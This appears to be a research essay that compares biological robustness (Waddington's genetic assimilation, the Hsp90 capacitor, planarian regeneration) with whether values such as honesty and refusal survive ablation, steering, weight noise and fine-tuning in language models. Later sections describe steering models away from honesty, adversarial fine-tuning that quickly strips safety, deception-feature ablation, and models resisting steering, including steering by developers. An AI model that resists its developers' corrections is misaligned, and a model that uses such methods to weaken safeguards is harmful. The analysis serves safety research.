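Waddington tested his ideas on fruit flies in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953). He heated pupae from a wild Edinburgh strain to 40 °C for four hours. Of the 2,213 adults in the first generation, 747 (34%) were missing part or all of one of the small veins that cross the wing. He found no such flies among those raised without the heat.

He then bred one line only from flies with the abnormal vein and another only from flies with normal wings, heating the pupae in every generation. From the fifth generation on, he heated the pupae when they were 21 to 23 hours old, because he had found that they were most sensitive at that age. By generation 20, nearly 98% of the flies in the first line had the abnormality. In the second line the figure fell to 6.7% in generation 16, then rose back to 27% for reasons that Waddington couldn't explain.

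In each generation he also raised some flies from the first line without heat. For 13 generations all of them had normal wings. A few abnormal flies appeared in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1 to 2%. By breeding from them he produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of the flies had the abnormality at an ordinary 25 °C. The abnormal vein had at first needed an unusual environment but now developed without one, a process he called genetic assimilation.

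The simplest explanation is that many genes each slightly increase a fly's tendency to develop the abnormality, which appears when their combined effect passes a threshold. Heat lowers the threshold. In generation 16, 85% of heated flies and 1 to 2% of unheated flies had the abnormal vein. If the combined effect follows a bell curve, the average fly was about 1.0 standard deviation above the heated threshold and 2.2 below the ordinary one, so heat had lowered the threshold by about 3.2 standard deviations. Flies that looked identical at normal temperatures had therefore differed genetically all along. Selection brought together the variants scattered among them, until most flies passed even the ordinary threshold.

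Waddington argued that these variants already existed in the original strain, because the flies responded to selection almost at once. According to *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, he also reported that assimilation failed when he started from inbred flies, which vary little genetically. In another of his experiments, ether vapour made some flies develop what looked like a second pair of wings. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* describes a 1996 repeat of this experiment, which found that selection had favoured particular variants of the gene Ubx.

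Genome sequencing has since complicated this. In 2017, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the heat experiments and found that new mutations could also drive the process, according to the blog Genes to Genomes. But in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (2025), Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues traced a similar trait, extra wing veins, to variants the flies had carried from the start. Two of their four inbred lines died out under repeated heating. Of the remaining two, only one assimilated the trait, and it had begun with 3.9 times as much genetic variation as the other.

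As a control, Sabarís and colleagues also bred flies for extra veins without heating them, and the veins spread anyway. Waddington couldn't run this control because his unheated flies had nothing to select. The control showed that selection was enough, which the main experiment couldn't show because it combined selection with heating. The same problem arises when someone ablates part of a model and then trains it further, because the training alone might have changed the behaviour.

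### Hsp90 as a capacitor

Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. Many of those proteins help control development. In 1998, Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist studied fruit flies that had too little working Hsp90 because of a mutation or a drug. Some of these flies had abnormalities, which could affect almost any part of the adult body.

The kind of abnormality depended on where the flies came from. Lindquist told Harvard Magazine that English flies had "funny-looking legs" while Californian ones had "funny-looking eyestalks". The flies must already have carried different genetic variants whose effects appeared only when Hsp90 was weak, because random disruption of development would not have caused abnormalities that differed by origin.

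Rutherford and Lindquist then bred from the abnormal flies. The abnormalities became common and soon appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90, much as Waddington's broken veins had appeared without heat. They compared Hsp90 to a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge and releases it later. On this view, genetic variants build up without visible effect while Hsp90 works. When stress damages many proteins at once, there is too little Hsp90 for all of them, so the variants take effect and selection can act on them.

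Experiments on cress and yeast supported the finding (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016, *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*). Biologists began to describe Hsp90 as a buffer, a mechanism that keeps underlying variation from showing in the outcome. But buffering may not need a special protein. *Channelling Evolution* (Niven, 2004) describes how Bergman and Siegal simulated networks of ten genes that regulate one another. Populations founded by individuals with one gene missing varied much more than populations with the full network.

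### Why exposed variation doesn't prove lost robustness

Because individuals differ more when Hsp90 is weak, many biologists inferred that it normally protects them against mutations. But in wild populations, selection has already removed many of the variants that do visible harm while Hsp90 is working, and it can't remove those whose effects Hsp90 hides. Researchers who study a wild population will therefore find plenty of hidden variants, even if hardly any new mutations are of that kind.

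An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a mutation changes a trait by a when Hsp90 works and by b when it doesn't. Among new mutations, a and b both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so Hsp90 doesn't change the typical size of a new mutation's effect. If selection then removes mutations with a large a until the standard deviation of a is 0.3, the standard deviation of b among the surviving mutations is √(0.5² × 0.3² + 1 − 0.5²), or about 0.88.

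Disabling Hsp90 in this population nearly triples the spread, although Hsp90 wasn't protecting against anything. The spread would more than double, to 0.79, even if losing Hsp90 made every mutation's effect 10% weaker. In that case, the organisms would become more robust to new mutations while their hidden variation became visible.

A fair test of Hsp90 requires mutations that selection has barely affected. In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used a set of such mutations carried by 94 lines of yeast with a common ancestor. Over about 2,000 generations, researchers had restarted each line 100 times, each time from one randomly chosen colony, so harmful mutations could survive almost as easily as harmless ones. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew every line with and without a low dose of a drug that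 blocks Hsp90. They photographed hundreds of cells from each and reduced features such as the angle of the bud to 29 measures of shape.

With the drug, the lines differed significantly less on seven of the 29 measures and significantly more on none. So Hsp90 tends to strengthen the effects of new mutations rather than buffer them. But in four collections of yeast from breweries and the wild, the drug tended to make the strains differ more, as earlier studies had found. To check whether the result in the 94 lines came from a peculiarity of their ancestor, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two natural strains. Selection had never filtered the offspring's combinations of genes, and the drug tended to reduce the differences among these offspring too.

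The drug, however, mainly changed how the strains ranked. A strain with an unusually wide bud angle might have an unusually narrow one once Hsp90 was blocked, while the overall spread hardly changed. Schell and colleagues suggest calling Hsp90 a "global modifier" because it alters the effects of many variants in many ways. That seems more accurate than "buffer", at least for yeast cell shape. Hsp90 might still protect other traits, or other organisms, against new mutations, but showing this would take more than disabling it in a wild population and counting the abnormalities.

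### Beetles with small eyes

Another part of the capacitor idea is that hidden variants can be useful once released. For a long time there was little evidence of this in animals, because most of the abnormalities that appear when Hsp90 fails are harmful. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) report better evidence in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*.

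Researchers lowered Hsp90 in male red flour beetle pupae by RNA interference, which destroys a gene's messenger RNA before the cell can make protein from it. Among the males' grandchildren, 32 of 757 had small eyes, which nobody had seen before in this stock. The small-eyed beetles came from two of 15 families and made up slightly more than a quarter of each, roughly the share expected if both parents carry one copy of a recessive variant. A drug that blocks Hsp90 produced the same small eyes, and crosses indicated that the same genetic location was responsible.

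The small eyes persisted for generations in beetles with normal levels of Hsp90. Sayed and colleagues traced the trait to a stretch of DNA that includes atonal, a gene involved in forming light-sensing cells. Weakening atonal also gave beetles small eyes. Small-eyed and normal-eyed pairs had about the same number of offspring under an ordinary cycle of light and dark (21.0 and 20.4 on average), but small-eyed pairs had more under constant light (24.3 versus 18.3).

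This is good evidence for the capacitor idea as an account of how evolution can use hidden variation. It doesn't conflict with the yeast results, because the beetles came from a natural population that selection had already filtered, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also found hidden variants in populations of that kind.

The small-eyed beetles could also still produce normal eyes. When Sayed and colleagues fed some of them a drug that affects how cells package their DNA, 24% of the offspring had normal eyes. Nothing had to rebuild the instructions for making normal eyes. This resembles a model in which training has suppressed a behaviour but left whatever produces it in the weights.

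### When other genes make up for a loss

Geneticists have several ways to silence a gene, and the results don't always agree. A knockout destroys the gene itself, usually from the beginning of the organism's life. A knockdown leaves the gene in place but reduces what it produces, as RNA interference does. A knockout ought to do more damage, since it removes the product entirely, but sometimes it does less. One explanation is genetic compensation, in which other genes change their activity and take over some of the missing gene's work. A knockdown may not trigger the same response. (It may also look worse only because the chemicals involved disturb other genes, so researchers have to rule that out first.)

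Niven discusses a similar puzzle in nerve cells, whose electrical activity depends on ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out. Experiments that block a channel with a drug suggest that losing it should be serious, yet many knockout animals, which lack the channel from birth, have nerve cells that work almost normally. Calcium inside the cell seems to act as a gauge of activity. If losing one channel makes the cell too active, calcium builds up, the cell makes more of another channel, and its activity falls back towards the usual level.

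The repair is often incomplete. Niven studied light-sensing cells in the eyes of flies that lack one type of channel. Changes in other channels partly made up for the loss, but the cells still processed visual information less well than normal ones.

These flies regained much of the function without regaining the missing channel. A model might likewise start giving truthful answers again through a new mechanism, which might fail in situations that the original could handle. A regrowth test should therefore cover more situations than those where researchers first noticed the recovery.

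The result also depends on how much the system could adjust before the test. The drug shows what a channel does in a cell that developed relying on it, while the knockout shows how well an animal manages after developing without the channel. Ablating a component in a trained model as it runs is more like using the drug. To imitate the knockout, researchers would have to train the network without the component from the start.

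### Reliable development and regrowth

Canalization means that development reaches the same outcome from many starting points. Regeneration means that an organism regrows a finished structure after losing it. Many planarians, which are small flatworms, can regrow a severed head, including the brain, and a piece from the middle of the body can become a whole worm. They can do this because stem cells throughout their bodies keep dividing and can turn into whatever cells are missing.

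An organism can develop consistently under varying conditions without being able to regrow lost parts, and it can regrow lost parts without developing consistently. Fruit flies develop nearly identical wing veins in a wide range of conditions, but an adult that loses a wing never grows a new one. A willow grows a new crown after someone cuts it back to the trunk, but two willows grown from cuttings of the same tree will branch differently.

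The two abilities call for different experiments on language models:

| In biology | In language models |
|---|---|
| Canalization: raise many animals with different genes in different environments | Train many models from different random seeds and on different data |
| Return to a path: disturb an embryo and let it go on developing | Damage a model partway through training, then finish the training |
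| Regeneration: remove part of an adult and see whether it grows back | Lesion one finished model and see whether the behaviour returns |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If 50 models trained from different seeds and samples of data all became honest, honesty would be a canalized result of that way of training. That result would not show that any of the 50 could regain honesty after losing it. Goertzel's proposal tests regeneration by damaging a copy of one working system and timing its recovery. Even if the system scored well, repeating its training might not produce the same value.

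### Measuring robustness

Sato defines canalization as a decrease in the variance of outcomes without a shift in their average, so nobody can detect it in a single animal or model. Suppose one training recipe produces ten models whose honesty scores average 57 with a standard deviation of 2, and another produces ten with the same average but a standard deviation of 10. A researcher who trained only one model with each recipe might get 57 both times and see no difference.

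Some of the spread will come from the test itself. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues similarly had to separate the differences between yeast strains from the variation among cells of the same strain. If a model is honest 57% of the time and researchers test it on 500 independent questions, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The first recipe's standard deviation of 2 is therefore no more than we should expect from ten identical models, but the second recipe's 10 is far too large to come from the test alone.

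A trait can also be robust to one kind of disturbance and sensitive to another. *Temperature Stress Mediates Decanalization and Dominance of Gene Expression in Drosophila melanogaster* compares two strains of fruit fly at four temperatures. At 18 °C the genetic differences between the strains had almost no effect on gene activity, but at stressful temperatures many differences in activity appeared. Sato describes unpublished work by Hughes and colleagues on nematode worms, which normally have two rows of 16 cells of a particular type. Weakening one chaperone gene made the number of these cells vary more only in warm conditions, while weakening a related gene did so without warming. Calling a value robust therefore means little unless we know which value it is and which disturbance it withstood. A value that appears with every random seed might still depend heavily on the training data.

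Two systems that look the same on one test can also differ on another. While breeding for the broken vein, Waddington set up several lines of flies that rarely showed it at 25 °C. Two of these lines had rates of 0.8% and 1%, but when he raised them at 18 °C, the rates were 0.5% and 46%. Similarly, the ship-dispatching models that Baines and colleagues trained talked about their charter in similar ways but acted differently. To compare how firmly two models hold a value, researchers need to test them under several conditions, including some absent from both models' training.

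The mistake about Hsp90 could easily recur with language models. A developer may train 20 versions of a model and release the five that do best on an honesty test. These five will have similar scores because the developer chose them that way. Their scores may spread out after fine-tuning on harmless data, even if fine-tuning didn't destroy any mechanism that kept them honest. As in the invented population of mutations, the spread could grow because the developer selected on the scores from before fine-tuning and not on those from after it. Researchers could avoid mistaking this spread for the loss of such a mechanism by studying all 20 versions.

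### Where the comparison breaks down

Training a language model has no direct counterpart to natural selection, because models don't reproduce. Waddington's flies passed on different combinations of genes, and he chose which flies could breed. Training adjusts the weights of a single network. Developers do choose between versions and reuse training methods that worked, which is a little like selection, but the versions don't inherit random variations from two parents.

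A trait's reliability is weaker evidence of its usefulness in a language model than in an animal. Waddington presumed that natural selection had canalized development because normal organs are close to the best outcome for the animal. On his theory, a trait that develops very reliably has probably been useful for a long time. A language model's traits have no such history. If every model trained on a certain dataset opens its answers with a compliment, the likely reason is that the dataset is full of compliments. The habit could appear with every random seed and still be trivial or easy to remove.

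Repair by cells has no direct counterpart in a model either. Nearly every cell in a planarian contains the worm's whole genome, so even a small fragment has the instructions for rebuilding the missing parts. There is no reason to expect a model to contain a spare copy of a value such as honesty, and its weights don't divide or move into the damaged area. When further training restores a value, the optimiser and the data do work that the worm's own cells would do, so the speed of recovery depends on them as well as on the model. Without further training, a network can compensate for damage only while it runs.

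## Recovery while the model runs, without retraining

A language model produces each word by passing information through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. Ablating one layer changes this total, so the outputs of later layers change too, sometimes in a way that makes up for part of the loss. Interpretability researchers call this form of compensation self-repair.

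### Self-repair between layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer ("baseball" in the Wagner example). They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and measured all the layers again.

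In the paper's examples, an attention layer slightly after the ablated layer contributed more to the answer, so the effect was named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, blocks of neurons that process one position in the text at a time, normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there adds 2 points to the score for "baseball", removing it lowers the score by only about 0.6.

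It isn't obvious why a network would have this ability, since nobody ablates its layers in ordinary use. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope with losing one.

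In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the removal of single attention heads, using ordinary text rather than factual statements. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in every model family they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes it overshot, so the model did better without the head.

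Part of the recovery came from rescaling. Before a model produces its answer, it divides the running total by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division magnifies everything that is left. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the score falls by only 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they warn that the figure is imprecise.

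Another part came from small groups of neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes what triggers the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but they came to suspect that much of it is a by-product of putting a network into a state that no real input would produce.

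### Does anything respond to the damage?

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, backup components seem to take over when others are removed. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads perform much of this task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

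Gong and colleagues found backups by comparing how much each head mattered before and after removing the three main heads. This comparison separated the eight known backups from other heads far better than any measurement on the intact model. The same backups did not stand out when they removed 16 other sets of three heads, even though removing those sets did similar damage. The compensation therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was disturbed.

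Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they turned it down in steps and measured what other components contributed at each step. Most contributions followed a straight line:

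E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is fixed for each component, and "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is gone. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. If own is 0 and γ is −1, it pulls against the verdict by 1 point in the normal model and contributes nothing when the signal is gone. This change looks like the component is compensating for the lost signal.

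Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between. If components switched on only after a serious loss, the contributions should instead have stayed level and then risen sharply. The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, so the finding may not hold for longer writing.

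The two accounts may be compatible. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the normal model, 1 point when the signal is removed and 2 points when the signal is reversed. Gong and colleagues would interpret this as a dormant backup, whereas Ahmad and colleagues would interpret it as a fixed slope that was already present. Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup heads in GPT-2 do the same job as the main heads on other kinds of text, so these heads are active even when the model is intact.

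Layers partly offset one another even in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. This happened in five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The pattern was missing early in pretraining and grew stronger as pretraining went on. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest that activation steering often has to be strong to work partly because the next layer may undo some of its effect.

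Ablating an honesty direction could have little effect because the components that seem to compensate had been partly cancelling that direction all along. A small effect would therefore not show that something in the model had detected the loss of honesty and restored it. These experiments also measured facts, names and true-or-false verdicts, not values.

### Returning to the topic under steering

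Recovery can also happen during an answer, as the model writes and then reads its own words. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to organise a closet, while pushing their activations towards something unrelated. They took the directions for these pushes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activations into many separate features, often with a recognisable meaning. They set the strength of each push so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

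In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while steering boosted a feature for body positions throughout the response. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then the model wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics. A second model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

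Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The other four models, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2, each restarted and improved in less than 1% of steered answers. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. They counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any cases where a model returned to the subject without saying so. The difference between models could be due to size, architecture or training.

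Recovery was also most common when the push was slightly weaker than the chosen level. A weak push left little to correct, and a very strong one turned the answer into repetitive nonsense.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the recovery by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. They picked out 26 features that differed. Switching these off lowered the share of answers with a restart by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Switching off random features that were about equally active did not reduce recovery, so the 26 features do contribute to restarts. However, most restarts still happened with them switched off.

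### Is the model only reading its own text?

A model that has just written an off-topic paragraph about body positions might correct itself because it can read that paragraph, as it would correct anyone's off-topic text, without any internal sign that its activations have been disturbed. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of steered answers to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% of matched answers under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less likely to succeed.

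That leaves the question of how the model stays on the subject afterwards, with the steering still on. On-topic text tends to lead to more on-topic text, so the correction might simply carry itself forward. The researchers took 447 episodes of recovery and scored how relevant the text was under three conditions, all with steering:

| What came before the scored text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
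| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for (30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7), or about 47%, of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues can't yet say what explains the rest. The wording of a correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary text, or correcting may involve other parts of the network. Selection might also contribute. They define recovery as a restart that improves the answer, so if all 447 episodes met that definition, the model's own corrections were selected for success, while the text written after the matching passages was not.

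Prompting had a much larger effect than any of the features. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after any drift, restarts by Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed at about half. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also led to more attempts without increasing the share that succeeded.

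In all these cases, the model returned to the topic. The user's question stays in the context for the whole answer, so the model always has something to return to. A removed value may leave no such reference point. If someone steers a model away from honesty and a customer asks about a product under investigation, a lie would be on topic and well written, and nothing in it would stand out as body positions do in a lesson on probability. The prompt might contain the facts, but it might also contain pressure to hide them.

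McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering related to honesty or harm, which they call the most important open case. A first experiment could steer a model away from honesty on the MASK items and count how often it takes back a false statement. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a model can't distinguish hostile steering from beneficial steering, so it might equally resist a developer steering it towards honesty.

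### Safety basins

Steering changes a model's activations, but researchers can also disturb its weights directly by adding a small random number to each one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did this to models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested their general knowledge, maths, coding and safety. The safety test measured how the models handled harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, not a broader value.

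As the noise grew, the scores stayed exactly the same up to a certain point, then collapsed. A plot with failure as height shows a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 (the standard deviation of the number added to each weight). In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general ability, but in the Mistral model they tested it was much narrower.

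By contrast, when Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, a very small step along it removed every ability. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Ten steps of training on harmful examples broke Qwen's safety but not its maths and coding abilities.

A theorem in the paper helps to show how different the two cases are. If a model with noise of size σ scores p on a test, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a total distance d, the noisy version still scores at least

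Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, which are close to the measured values for Qwen's safety, the guarantee is 61% at a distance of 0.003 and only 24% at 0.006. But random noise of that size, spread over some seven billion weights, moves the model a total distance of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 250. The model can therefore travel more than 80,000 times further in a random direction than the theorem allows for a chosen one. A test that uses only random noise could make a value look very secure when a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning would remove it.

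The flat floor also depends partly on how answers are scored. AdvBench counts each answer as safe or unsafe. If noise lowers the probability of a refusal from 99% to 60%, a model that always gives its most probable answer will still refuse every time. When Chen and colleagues used tests based on probabilities, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They argue that scoring explains only part of the flatness, because inside the basin the models often reworded their answers and still got them right.

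### Why a flat floor doesn't bring a value back

A model that still refuses harmful requests after noise is added has tolerated the noise, but the damage remains. The word "basin" suggests recovery, as in Waddington's valleys, where the slope makes a displaced ball roll back. This model is more like a ball on a flat floor, which stays where it was pushed.

The difference appears when the damage is repeated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety collapses once the noise in the weights passes 0.01, and that each round adds independent noise of 0.003. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 11 rounds it is 0.003 × √11, or 0.00995, and the safety score is still perfect. In the twelfth round the total reaches 0.0104 and safety collapses.

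Suppose a repair like the one in Goertzel's scheme halves the accumulated disturbance before each new round. The total then levels off at 0.003 × √(4/3), or about 0.0035, and the model remains safe after any number of rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the models with and without repair would have identical scores. An experimenter who damaged each model once and tested it a month later could not tell them apart.

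Further training could supply a slope, because it works on probabilities, which do change inside the basin. Training on examples of refusal would probably push a weakened model back towards refusing firmly, but this would be relearning. The shape of the basin doesn't show whether training on unrelated data would do the same.

### Another route to the same value

A model can express a value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. If these two kinds of expression use different parts of the network, a value removed from one part might still be available through the other. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and prompted expression of ten basic human values, including benevolence, security and power.

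They collected answers to real user questions, some with no special instructions and some with a prompt telling the model to hold a certain value. Within each set, they subtracted the average activations of answers that did not express the value from those of answers that did. This gave two directions for each value, which they call intrinsic and prompted. The two directions only partly overlapped.

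Next, they removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, and steered Qwen 2.5 7B with what was left. The figures below show how much the value's score increased, averaged across ten values and five languages. In one format the model picked an answer on a six-point scale, and in the other it wrote freely and a judge scored the result out of ten.

| Direction added | Six-point questionnaire | Free answers |
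|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic direction kept 27%. On free answers, both kept about half. The questionnaire result suggests that prompting is largely independent of the trained value. The free answers support this much less, and they are closer to how people use models.

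The rest of the prompted direction also seems to have little to do with any particular value. The differences between the prompted and intrinsic directions were similar across all ten values, and steering along their average made models more compliant with instructions in general, including instructions to answer harmful requests. So a prompt may produce honest answers partly by making the model more obedient, which could also lead it to lie if the next prompt asked it to.

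Han and colleagues added directions and strengthened neurons, but they did not remove a trained value and then try to restore it with a prompt. Their results make this kind of substitution plausible but don't demonstrate it. Someone could test it by ablating a model's intrinsic honesty direction and measuring honesty with and without an instruction to be honest. If honesty recovered only with the instruction, the trained disposition would still be missing. A regrowth test should therefore leave out any system prompt that mentions the value, because the effect of a company's standing instructions to its chatbot could be mistaken for regrowth.

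### Damaging the model twice

Compensation in GPT-2 is evidence of redundancy, since several attention heads can supply the right name. In Llama 3.3 70B, it is evidence that the model corrects errors, at least when they are visible in the text. If redundancy or error correction also applied to a model's values, it could help the model withstand an attack on them.

But this redundancy is limited. GPT-2 does almost as well after researchers remove its three main heads, but it then depends on heads that it could previously have done without. Nothing replaces that spare capacity, just as an animal that copes with a missing gene by relying on others still lacks the gene. Pruned networks can regain lost abilities if researchers retrain them, but that recovery comes from the optimiser's changes to the weights.

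Researchers could look for this hidden loss by damaging the model a second time. They would ablate some of the components that support a value, wait until the behaviour recovered, and then apply the same range of further damage to the recovered model and to an intact copy. If the value had regrown, the recovered model should withstand about as much damage as the copy. If other components were only compensating for the missing ones, it should fail with less damage. The test might therefore distinguish two models that both score 55 for honesty after the first ablation, where one has several other components supporting its honesty and the other has only one.

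## Relearning what was ablated or unlearned

Further training can rebuild what researchers removed from a model. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons in each model by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, and switched off the top half. Then they trained the model on the labelling task again.

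In one of the models, DistilBERT, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. After two more passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. In the Hydra effect, later layers immediately compensate for a missing layer, but here recovery required changes to the weights.

This was relearning rather than re-formation, because the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names. DistilBERT had originally learned the task in three passes through the same data, so recovering in two isn't clearly faster than learning it the first time. The damage also went well beyond one concept, since F1 fell by about 95% on place names and 96% on all names together.

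For DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues also switched off the same number of neurons at random:

| F1 score of DistilGPT2 | Place-name neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Random pruning did more damage, and the model recovered from it too. Lo and colleagues point out that this recovery was slower, and conclude that removing concept neurons triggers more directed relearning. But the randomly pruned model had more to recover, and it gained more in the first two passes (0.111 compared with 0.069). Further training may simply lead any damaged network to recover.

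The concept also moved. DistilBERT's last layer originally held 22% of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9%, and the layer two before it held the most, at 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across layers. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with a related role were primed to take over, though they caution that the link is uncertain. Part of the shift may come from their measure, which only ranks neurons against one another, so others move up when the strongest are removed. Still, a test of whether a value has returned should include components that didn't originally carry it.

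### Ten cycles of removing deception

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeated the removal ten times on DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, targeting a behaviour closer to a value. The behaviour was giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one, which is much narrower than dishonesty because a model that lies on request is also following instructions.

In each cycle, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to split two layers' activations into features, scored each feature for its link to deception, and switched off up to 50 of the highest-scoring ones. The model then trained for five passes on 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. The deception score dropped sharply after each ablation and recovered during the training, often to above its earlier level. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles.

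The recovery that Kapelko calls "functional regeneration" was also relearning, because the recovery phase trained the model only on false statements, which were examples of the behaviour that was supposed to grow back.

The deception score is also hard to interpret. For each feature, it divides the highest activation on false statements by the average activation on true ones. A feature that responds the same way to both, with an average activation of 0.5 and a peak of 10, would score 20 despite having nothing to do with deception. The score also measures activations rather than how often the model gives false answers. Switching off random features would have shown whether the chosen ones mattered, and Kapelko lists this control as missing.

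The rise in perplexity might mean, as Kapelko argues, that deception is intertwined with general language ability. However, most of the rise happened during training on the false statements, and fifty passes over the same 1,000 sentences could harm a small model even without ablation. Training an unablated copy in the same way would show how much the training alone raises perplexity.

This experiment could test for regrowth by training the model on ordinary text after each ablation. If the model then began to produce false answers more readily than a control with random features removed, that would be evidence of regrowth. The researchers would have to search for the relevant features again in every cycle. Kapelko first tried switching off the same features throughout, but fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations, and perplexity rose as high as 120 after the first round.

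### Suppression and removal

Research on unlearning has better controls, although it deals mostly with knowledge rather than values. Its central problem is to distinguish knowledge that is suppressed but still in the weights from knowledge that has been removed.

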